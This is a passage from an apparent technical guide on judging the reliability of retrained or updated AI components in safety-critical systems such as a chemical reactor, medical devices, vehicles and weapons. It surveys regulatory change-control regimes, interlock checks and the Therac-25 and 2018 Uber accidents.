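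Updates make it even harder to demonstrate reliability from operating hours. Daniels and Tudor note that any change to the software restarts the count unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. If a plant retrains its model every month, no version runs for more than about 730 hours on one machine, which is only enough to support a claim of less than one failure in about 240 hours.

Restarting the count may even be too generous when a failure prompted the update. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the old successes and the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one example, a program needs 4,602 successful demands to reach a given level of confidence if it has never failed, and about 9,200 in all if it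 has failed once. If the failure came after 1,000 successes, about 8,200 more are needed, compared with 4,602 if the count restarts.

### How far the old version's record carries over

Under IEC 61508, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Discarding years of evidence of good operation because of a small change seems wasteful, and Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider it reasonable to object that the rule is too harsh. Small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old record should still count for something, though it is hard to say how much.

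Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate an answer. Suppose the engineers know that the old system's pfd is p, and they are confident to degree c that the new one is no worse. If they are right, the new pfd is at most p. If they are wrong, nothing they know rules out a system that fails every time, so the new pfd could be as high as 1. Weighting the two cases gives an upper bound on the expected pfd before any testing:

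expected new pfd ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, the bound is 0.011, eleven times the old value, and the 1 percent doubt accounts for 0.01 of it. If the old system had been ten times better, with a pfd of 0.0001, the bound would fall only to 0.0101. An excellent record therefore does little to lower the bound until the engineers have strong evidence that the new version is no worse.

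Tests of the new version reduce the bound quickly at first. The next figures also allow a 1 percent doubt about whether the old pfd was really below 0.001:

| Failure-free tests of the new version | Bound with c = 0.9 | Bound with c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Ten tests lower the bound so much because the worst case was a system that always fails, and ten successes rule that out. But no number of tests brings the bound below 0.001, since a system only as good as the old one could have passed them all. To go lower, the engineers need evidence that the old system's probability of failure was below 0.001. The bound is an average over everything they consider possible, so it can't replace a 95 percent confidence claim.

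Littlewood and colleagues show that engineers will be too optimistic if they take their beliefs about the old system's pfd as the starting point, or prior, for the new one and update them with the new tests, even if they are certain that the new system is better. The old beliefs include some chance that the system is very bad. A few successful tests eliminate the very bad values and leave mostly good ones, but a replacement for a very bad system might be only moderately bad and pass the same tests easily. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected pfd of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests, this method gives about 9 in a million for the new system, while the cautious bound is 26 in a million.

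Salako and colleagues ask when a claim of improvement reduces the testing that a new version needs. They use figures for a self-driving car that should cause less than one fatal accident in 100 million miles. Its makers are 90 percent confident beforehand that it meets a goal a hundred times stricter. With no reference to an older version, it needs 75.5 million fatality-free miles to reach 95 percent confidence. Bringing in the older version has mixed results:

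- **Short old record.** Arguing from improvement takes more new miles than ignoring the old version, even with 95 percent confidence that the new one is no worse.
- **Old record between about 10 million and 1 billion miles.** In most of the cases they studied, more old miles mean fewer new ones, and in one example the number needed falls to zero.
- **Extremely long old record.** The new miles needed grow without limit, because the stated beliefs still allow a superb old version to have a successor that is just bad enough to miss the target.
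- **Weak confidence in the improvement.** If it is lower than the 90 percent confidence in the goal, raising it slightly makes no difference.

They expect readers to find the belief behind the third result absurd. The remedy is to state the evidence that rules it out, such as a reason why the new version must share the old one's strengths. Dropping the case without such evidence would make the calculation optimistic again.

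### What "no worse" has to mean

The bound therefore depends mainly on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of nobody who had put a number on it in practice. One way to estimate c is from the history of similar changes. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, again assuming no other knowledge, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty harmless retrainings in a row would give a c of 21/22, or about 0.95, and a bound of 0.046 for p = 0.001. Raising c to 0.99 would take 98 harmless retrainings in a row. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed a harmful retraining, which is doubtful if there were few demands on the safeguards in that time.

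The nature of the change can provide better evidence. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system should fail only where the old one also failed, so it is almost certainly no worse. Retraining provides no such assurance, because the new model can fail in cases the old one handled correctly.

"No worse" is also ambiguous. Littlewood and Strigini describe a new alarm that misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. Whether it is safer depends on the operator, who may start to ignore it. Salako and Muhammad found that failure records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the analyst tries to use them cautiously. The engineers should therefore make the comparison separately for each kind of failure and, given the result for fog, for each situation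 that matters.

The comparison must also cover the whole system. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the system less reliable. This happened with the simulated car, where the better driver crashed more often than the worse one once emergency braking was included.

### The cost of delay

While engineers review a new version, the old one stays in service and may be the more dangerous of the two. Sometimes that risk should outweigh the case for further review. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes a general rule for model maintenance, which is to intervene when the expected cost of keeping a stale model exceeds the cost of intervening. For a safety-critical system, the cost of intervening has to include the chance that the new model is worse.

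Suppose a function has one demand a year and a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, and the new version is expected to halve that probability. Delaying release by a month would add about 0.00004 expected hazardous events. Releasing at once, with 99 percent confidence that the new version is sound, could add as many as 0.0008 over the same month, about twenty times more. But this assumes that a bad version would fail on every demand. If it failed on 1 demand in 20, the expected gain and loss from releasing at once would be roughly equal, and the engineers could reasonably argue for release.

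How much scrutiny a change deserves depends mainly on how much harm a faulty version could do, and a short series of tests can establish much of that. The first few days of review are usually worth the delay, but by the tenth week further review may not be.

The two versions are also not always the only options, though people who raise this objection tend to assume they are. The reactor can run on its conventional controller at 175 °C during the review, which lowers production but avoids both models. A car maker that finds its detector misses pedestrians in rain can switch the feature off in rain. Where there is no such alternative, a quicker and narrower review may be right, with the reasons recorded.

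Some suppliers replace their models faster than a customer can review them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what conclusions evaluations of AI systems can support, acknowledges that rapid turnover may make a proposed use impractical, but rejects this as a reason to apply an old model's results to a new one. A plant that needs two months for a review and gets a new model every month should either have the supplier freeze a version or use the model for something less dangerous.

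### Too many reviews

A reviewer who has to examine every change in depth will soon lack the time to examine any of them properly. Suppose 50 changes arrive in a month and the reviewer has 20 hours. Dividing the time equally gives each change 24 minutes. If 45 of them can be cleared in five minutes each, the other five get more than three hours each. Limited time is therefore a reason to grade changes by how much scrutiny they need, rather than to review all of them lightly.

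*When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests keeping the work manageable by reopening only the evidence whose conditions an update changes. The amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the evidence has to support. This approach helps less with retraining a network than with, say, adding a new display, because a retrained network is very opaque.

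Engineers can also concentrate on the cases where the old and new versions behave differently, since the new version can't be worse where its answer is the same. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method in which both models run on the same inputs and people judge only the cases where the outputs differ. In the experiments, 98 percent of harmless updates, such as routine retraining, needed no human judgements. Two reactor optimisers will rarely propose the same temperature, so the engineers would have to choose how small a difference counts as agreement, perhaps 0.5 °C.

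But two models that agree on recorded inputs may still differ in situations missing from the recording. The comparison also doesn't cover anything outside the model. If an engineer changed only the approval threshold, the two models would agree on every input and the update would pass without anyone reviewing it.

Grading can let a harmful change through, because a change with a low grade gets little scrutiny. To reduce this risk, the engineers choose the higher grade when they can't decide, and they occasionally review a low-grade change in full to see whether the grade was right.

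### Grading three updates to the reactor

Suppose the invented reactor's engineers have three updates waiting. The first retrains the optimiser on last year's data without changing its inputs, limits or ten-minute pace. The second is the faster optimiser, which has more authority in practice. The third raises the threshold for operator approval from moves above 2 °C to moves above 5 °C. The worst outcome of all three is a runaway reaction, so the engineers can't use severity to decide which update needs the most scrutiny.

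| Update | Size of the edit | Effect on the safeguards | Can a simulator settle the main question? | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights, same limits | Every parameter | Probably small, if behaviour stays similar | Mostly | Standard |
| Faster optimiser, more authority | A new model | Less margin and less time for several of them | Mostly | Deep |
| Approval threshold from 2 °C to 5 °C | One number | No operator approval for moves between 2 °C and 5 °C | No | Deepest |

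**Retraining the weights** changes more parameters than any of the other edits, but every safeguard stays in place and the optimiser can't act faster than before. The engineers run both versions on a year of recorded data and examine the proposals that differ by more than 0.5 °C. They then simulate a range of disturbances to check that the reactor still runs near 182 °C and the overshoot stays below 4 °C. If both hold, a few days of review are enough. If the reactor settles at 188 °C, the retrained version has the same problem as the faster optimiser and gets the same grade.

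The impact analysis found that the faster optimiser leaves less margin before the trip and can climb quickly in small, unapproved moves. The engineers can measure most of this in the simulator and restore some of the old margin by limiting the total climb in any ten minutes. An independent process-safety engineer should check the results, because the project team has reasons to want the faster version.

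An engineer can raise the approval threshold in a few seconds. With the old optimiser, an unapproved climb from 175 °C to the cap then takes three moves instead of eight, or about half an hour. More seriously, nobody has to approve a move of 4 °C, whatever is happening in the plant.

The approval records may show what the operators were contributing, which the simulator can't. Suppose the optimiser proposed 1,000 moves between 2 °C and 5 °C last year and the operators refused 20. After the change, about 20 such moves a year will go ahead. The engineers should read all 20 refusals. An operator may have refused a move because of planned maintenance on the cooling water, which no instrument recorded. Without that refusal, the trip and the quench would have been the only protection.

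The other 980 moves caused no trouble, but they are less reassuring than they look because they happened only when an operator thought the conditions were suitable. Test conditions have to resemble those of future use, and in future these moves will happen under all conditions.

Even if the engineers found no refusals in 300 proposals, they could claim with 95 percent confidence only that operators would refuse fewer than 1 in 100, which still allows almost ten refusals a year. The operators might also have approved every proposal without checking it. The review therefore needs people who know how the control room works, and it may take longer than the simulations for the retrained model.

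The grades also depend on the order of the updates. If the engineers release the faster optimiser first and raise the threshold a month later, the setpoint can climb from 175 °C to the cap in three minutes without anyone approving it. A reviewer who considered only the second change might still assume ten-minute moves. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build trust in a product if each one stays in service long enough to gain a record and the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. When updates arrive too quickly for that, the engineers should compare each new version with the last one they reviewed in full, so that the review covers every change since then.

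## Which changes need outside approval

The reactor's engineers set their own levels of scrutiny, but in some industries an outside body must also approve an update before it goes into service. In the United States, a company that makes AI software for hospitals may need a regulator's consent to retrain its model, while a chemical company can usually retrain one without outside approval. Under nearly all of these rules, the company first judges whether its change is big enough to need review, so a poor impact analysis can keep a dangerous update from reaching the regulator.

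### Medical devices in the United States

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After that, regulation 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new 510(k) submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Retraining can easily affect safety, so a manufacturer that retrains its model every quarter could wait much of the year for decisions.

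A predetermined change control plan avoids the wait. The manufacturer describes its future updates in the original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August of that year, recommends three parts:

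- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and what results the version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

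Under the December 2024 text of the guidance, which Innolitics reproduces, the protocol should keep the device safe and effective for every population it is meant for. A change that improves average performance but makes the device worse for children would fail that condition if the device is also meant for children.

StarFish Medical, a device developer, says a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Smaller changes can go ahead without a plan, and larger changes outside the plan still need FDA review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for telling these cases apart. The manufacturer works through it without the FDA.

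The most important limit is that a planned change must stay within the device's intended use, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) explains in its reading of the earlier final text. The guidance favours changes that improve performance through retraining, add new sources of the same type of input, or extend the device's use in a limited way, such as to a particular group of patients.

Suppose a program marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist then reads the whole scan. A plan could cover retraining the program to miss fewer tumours, but it could not sensibly cover an update that files "normal" scans without showing them to the radiologist, because the program would then be diagnosing those scans alone. The FDA treats programs that assist a clinician and programs that diagnose alone as different kinds of device, so removing the approval step means a new application, even if the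 model's parameters stay the same.

Some updates weaken the clinician's role without removing it. A new version might tick "normal" in advance, or return results so quickly that the hospital halves the time for reading each scan. The stated intended use stays the same. The manufacturer should test such an update with radiologists, because the model's accuracy figures alone won't show whether radiologists still catch its mistakes.

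### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as well as AI in many regulated products. Chemical reactors are not listed, though product law on pressure equipment might bring parts of them under the Act. Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

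A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. The definition is in Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with the latest amendments. In outline:

substantial modification = the provider did not foresee the change in the first assessment, and the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose

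The requirements cover several of the safeguards in the reactor example. Article 14 requires that people can oversee, override and stop the system. Article 15 requires robustness against errors, which the provider may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. An update that leaves operators too little time to intervene could therefore count as a substantial modification, even if the stop button works as before.

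Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in service don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA also accepts plans for future changes, but it reads each plan before authorising it. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the listed high-risk uses do their own conformity assessment, so a provider may write a plan for future changes and also be the only one to approve it. An independent assessor, known as a notified body, takes part mainly where product law already requires one.

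It is also unclear how precisely a provider must foresee a change. A statement such as "The model will be retrained periodically" would cover almost any change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a think-tank report from June 2026, notes that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until the guidelines settle this, a provider would be wise to state which data it will use for retraining, how much the model's behaviour may change and which tests a new version must pass.

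None of these high-risk duties applies yet at the end of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a large update after the deadline can bring an old system under the Act.

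Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. A waterworks that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own data could become responsible for the whole conformity assessment.

### Self-evolving machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines substantial modification more narrowly. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

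An update that makes a robot arm swing faster near people is probably a substantial modification if the remedy is a light curtain wired into the safety controls. Whoever made the update then takes on the manufacturer's duties. The update probably isn't a substantial modification if a lower speed limit in software is enough, even though the danger without the remedy is the same.

For control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour, the regulation requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space and that people can correct it at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then alter settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For software-based safety systems, the machine must also record data on safety-related decisions.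 In the reactor, similar rules would prohibit the optimiser from raising its own cap.

Machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions also need assessment by a notified body. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so manufacturers can't be sure whether it includes a network that is frozen when shipped and replaced with a retrained version once a year. The Digital Omnibus amends this regulation too, and manufacturers need to work from the amended text.

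### Road vehicles

In the EU, Japan, the UK and many other countries, an approval authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 extends this to software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, showing that it has a sound system for managing updates. For each update, it must assess and document whether the change affects any approved system, adds or alters functions, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely.

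If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can accept the change, extend the approval or require further tests. An identification number links the approved systems to their software, so an inspector can check whether a car is running an approved version.

The weak point is how the manufacturer decides that an update doesn't affect an approved system. A retrained pedestrian detector may pass the same braking tests as its predecessor but perform worse in fog. If the manufacturer looks only at the official tests, it may conclude that nothing relevant has changed.

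UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver stop watching the road. It requires the system to ask the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. The manoeuvre normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the request. If an update makes the system recognise problems later, the driver can have less time to take over, even though the ten-second rule in the software hasn't changed.

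A broader UN regulation for automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. Manufacturers should check whether the country granting approval applies it yet. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road-safety agency does not approve updates in advance, but it can order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

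### Process plants and "replacement in kind"

The invented reactor would probably come under the Process Safety Management standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, if it held enough of a listed or flammable chemical. Paragraph (l) requires a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer has to address:

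- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before start-up. If the change alters the plant's process safety information, which includes its interlocks and safe operating limits, the employer must update the records. If a change to the plant is significant enough to require that update, the employer must also carry out a safety review before start-up. But the company authorises the change itself, and OSHA normally learns of it only through an inspection or an accident.

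The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. This exemption could remove most of the requirement. A plant can replace a worn-out pump with one of the same pressure rating, flow and materials without starting the procedure. An engineer could argue that a retrained optimiser also qualifies, since it reads the same thermometers, produces a setpoint in the same range and runs on the same server.

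The argument fails because that specification leaves out the behaviour the safeguards depend on. As the National Academies committee observed, training data is the closest thing a learned component has to a specification, and retraining changes the data. The reactor's engineers could write a better specification that requires at most one move every ten minutes, a usual temperature near 182 °C and an overshoot below 4 °C. The argument would be stronger for a retrained model that met all three requirements, but the model could still behave differently in a situation nobody had thought to specify.

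In the standard's non-mandatory Appendix C, OSHA also counts computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks among the equipment changes that a plant should manage. The safest rule is to treat every retrained model as a change and reserve "replacement in kind" for reinstalling an identical file on equivalent hardware. Under this rule, even a rollback is a change, because the plant may have adapted to the newer version.

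The threshold for operator approval is part of the operating procedures, so raising it from 2 °C to 5 °C also goes through the change procedure. Setpoint changes within the documented limits normally don't, and the optimiser may make thousands of them a year. The procedure must therefore cover replacing the component that chooses the setpoints.

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive adds an outside check for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. If a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review its safety documents and inform the authority of any updates in advance. The operator again judges whether the change is significant. Safety-related software in the plant may also come under the modification clause of IEC 61508.

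### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 version, available as an unofficial copy), governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, such as certain defences against incoming attacks.

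A new version of an approved weapon goes back to them if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved system. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially".

The threshold for requiring tests is lower. After the first operational tests, changes need further testing to confirm that they haven't degraded the system's critical safety features. Testers have to look for new operating states, such as a new way of moving from searching to attacking. This check suits conventional software, where engineers can list the states. A retrained network may have the same states as before but enter one of them in the wrong circumstances.

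The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The weapon should complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or prompt for further input. Operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off.

The senior review is less of a barrier than it appears. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Deputy Secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need. In 2019, a spokesperson told the publication that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

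These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* suggested improvements to it. A weapons programme should confirm which version applies before relying on the 2023 text.

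The memorandum also covers changes by suppliers, which most of the other regimes handle poorly. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A chemical plant could ask its supplier for the same term, but urgent safety fixes would then have to wait for approval too.

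Under a memo signed on 28 September 2026, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of a weapon that shoots down drones, for the same system and use, unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. But someone has to analyse the change to know whether it does. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November that the Defense Secretary had issued a corrected version, which programmes should use instead of the original.

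### Civil aviation

Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft, sorts design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or other features that affect airworthiness. Every other change is major. Major changes generally need approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), while a design company with the right authorisation can approve minor ones itself. A manufacturer would need strong evidence to classify the retraining of a landing aid as a minor change, since retraining could affect the aid's reliability in ways that are hard to detect.

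EASA has begun writing AI-specific rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, links this work to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which reach aviation through aviation law. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering AI that assists people and AI that works jointly with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

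Proposals don't bind manufacturers, so Part 21 still determines who approves a change. EASA's earlier concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers only models that finish learning before approval, which excludes any model that keeps learning in flight. For now, every retrained model is a new design that someone with the proper authority must approve on the ground.

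### The rules side by side

| Regime | What triggers a new review | Who decides | What the safeguards must do | Can planned updates avoid a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Manufacturer first, then the FDA | Stay safe and effective for the intended use, including the clinician's role | Yes, under a plan the FDA has authorised |
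| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Provider, with a notified body for some products | Let people oversee, override and stop the system | Yes, if the first assessment foresaw them |
| EU machinery, from January 2027 | An unforeseen change that raises risk and needs certain protective measures | Whoever makes the change, with a notified body for some learned safety functions | Keep the machine within its task, space and safety limits | Yes, if the manufacturer foresaw them |
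| Road vehicles under UN rules | An effect on an approved system | Manufacturer first, then the approval authority | Meet the approved performance, including handover to the driver | No general exemption |
| US process plants | Any covered change except replacement in kind | Employer | Match the updated safety information and procedures | No, but the employer approves its own changes |
| US weapons, 2023 directive | A substantial difference from the approved system | Senior defence officials | Preserve human judgement and ways to stop | No general exemption, but waivers exist |
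| EU civil aviation | A change in design | EASA, or an authorised design company for minor changes | Preserve airworthiness | No general exemption |

Only the first three regimes let a company settle future updates in advance, and only the FDA requires an outside body to approve the plan in every case.

### Faster fixes or unnoticed drift

Supporters of pre-authorised updates argue that waiting for approval can hurt people. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. Suppose a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans misses one serious case a week across all its hospitals, and retraining would fix this. Waiting 90 days for a decision would mean about 13 more missed cases. Manufacturers may also save up several fixes for one application, which makes the wait longer.

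A plan also requires the manufacturer to choose its tests and pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't pick the tests that make the new version look best. An ordinary application, written after the retraining, gives less protection against this.

The US counter-drone memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. This corrects a bias toward caution, since people usually blame a reviewer for approving something dangerous and rarely for approving something useful too late. But if only refusals need an explanation, reviewers could become too willing to approve requests.

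The main objection is that small changes add up. Suppose the reactor's owners had a plan that allowed any retrained optimiser whose usual temperature was within 1.5 °C of the previous version's. Five updates, each adding 1.2 °C, would all qualify:

| Update | Usual temperature | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last full review | Peak after a 16 °C disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
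| None | 182.0 °C | – | – | 198.0 °C |
| First | 183.2 °C | 1.2 °C | 1.2 °C | 199.2 °C |
| Second | 184.4 °C | 1.2 °C | 2.4 °C | 200.4 °C |
| Third | 185.6 °C | 1.2 °C | 3.6 °C | 201.6 °C |
| Fourth | 186.8 °C | 1.2 °C | 4.8 °C | 202.8 °C |
| Fifth | 188.0 °C | 1.2 °C | 6.0 °C | 204.0 °C |

The second update is no larger than the first, but after it the same disturbance reaches the trip at 200 °C. If the plan had measured the 1.5 °C limit from the last fully reviewed version, the second update would have exceeded it and gone to a reviewer.

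Testing errors accumulate too. If each harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). Simple approval policies regularly let performance deteriorate through a series of accepted updates. Policies designed to limit errors over the whole series kept bad approvals under control and still accepted most of the useful changes. The simulations assumed that the patient population and the source of data stayed the same, which is rarely true for long in a hospital.

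US device law already contains some protection. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, manufacturers should compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, rather than the version immediately before it. The 2022 law bars companies from using a version updated under a plan as the benchmark for a new device. The AI Act has no equally clear rule for comparing versions, and the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification would be a good place to add one.

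The objection is therefore strong against plans that measure each update from the previous version, but much weaker against narrow plans with a fixed baseline. Case-by-case review doesn't avoid the problem, because a reviewer who sees one small change at a time can miss the cumulative change just as easily. A sensible plan would cover retraining that leaves every safeguard's assumptions intact, and require a full review for any update that widens the component's authority or reduces human approval.

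Even a good plan covers only changes made by the company that wrote it. A manufacturer may retrain a scan-reading program within its plan while a hospital raises the alert threshold and shortens the time for reading each scan. Each change might be harmless alone, but nobody is responsible for reviewing all three together. Outsiders also cannot easily check how often this goes wrong, because an update under a plan needs no new application and so produces no new public summary of the device's performance.

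## Re-examining interlocks and limits on the AI's actions

The new optimiser doesn't change the reactor's trip at 200 °C or its cap at 190 °C. The engineers still need to check that nothing in the new installation can disable the trip, that the trip won't have to act too often, and that the 190 °C cap is still low enough.

### What the interlock shares with the AI component

An interlock protects against the AI component's mistakes only if the two don't fail for the same reason. The impact analysis found that the reactor's trip has its own thermometer and relay, but that finding came from drawings. Whoever installs the new version can add a link that no drawing shows, so the engineers check the plant itself, with no reactants in the vessel:

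| What could become shared | How an update can cause it | Check after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A technician connects the trip's thermometer to the optimiser as an extra input | Unplug the optimiser's inputs and confirm that the trip's reading stays the same |
| Power | The new server goes on the circuit that feeds the trip | Switch the server's circuit off and simulate 201 °C at the trip |
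| Computing | A larger model runs on a machine that also runs safety logic | Run the model at full load and time the safety logic's response |
| Code | The new version replaces a software library that a safeguard also uses | Compare the installed files and versions before and after |
| Valves and heaters | The optimiser gains direct control of a valve that the trip closes | Command the valve open while the trip is closing it |
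| Operating modes | A new automatic mode suspends a safeguard | List every safeguard that is off while the AI component is in control |

The code check matters even for safeguards that people call hardware. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a series of radiotherapy accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

If a second learned model checks the first, the two can also share training data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the consequences of actions. It warns that systems which use one model both to choose actions and to evaluate them can get both wrong for the same reason. Two separate models trained on the same plant records have a similar weakness. If the records contain no cooling failure, neither model has learned what one looks like.

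### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine relied on software for protection that its predecessors had in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and regulators' files. The Therac-6 and Therac-20 were existing machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, gave the software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. AECL also reused software from the Therac-6 and some routines from the Therac-20, though its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the Therac-20 routines.

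Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, and some of them died. Investigators later found that an older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error implicated in the deaths at Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody had recognised the problem. The software's good record on the older machine had depended partly on those interlocks.

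AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have revealed this. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

After a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a patient an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, modified the machines and told users that they were now safer. This first repair didn't solve the problem. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima, Washington, was modified that September and injured a patient in December. In 1987, AECL recalled all the machines for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

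Engineers who update an AI component can avoid part of this problem by reading the interlock's log as well as the accident record. If the reactor has never overheated but the optimiser has caused four trips, the optimiser has made four dangerous mistakes. Leveson and Turner also advise recording the reasons for design decisions, so that a later modification doesn't undo them by accident. For example, engineers would be less likely to remove a relay if a note explained that it was there because the software once failed.

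### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the factory emergency braking on the car, a Volvo XC90, was off at the time. That system could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system could misread the other's signals. The brake module also could not prioritize between braking commands from two systems. Volvo's safeguard had its own sensors and software, but it shared the radio spectrum and the brakes with the AI component.

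Uber's own system didn't fully replace the braking it had displaced. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the history of her movement. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had designed the system to suppress braking for the next second, then allow hard braking only if this would avoid the crash altogether. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was looking down at her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

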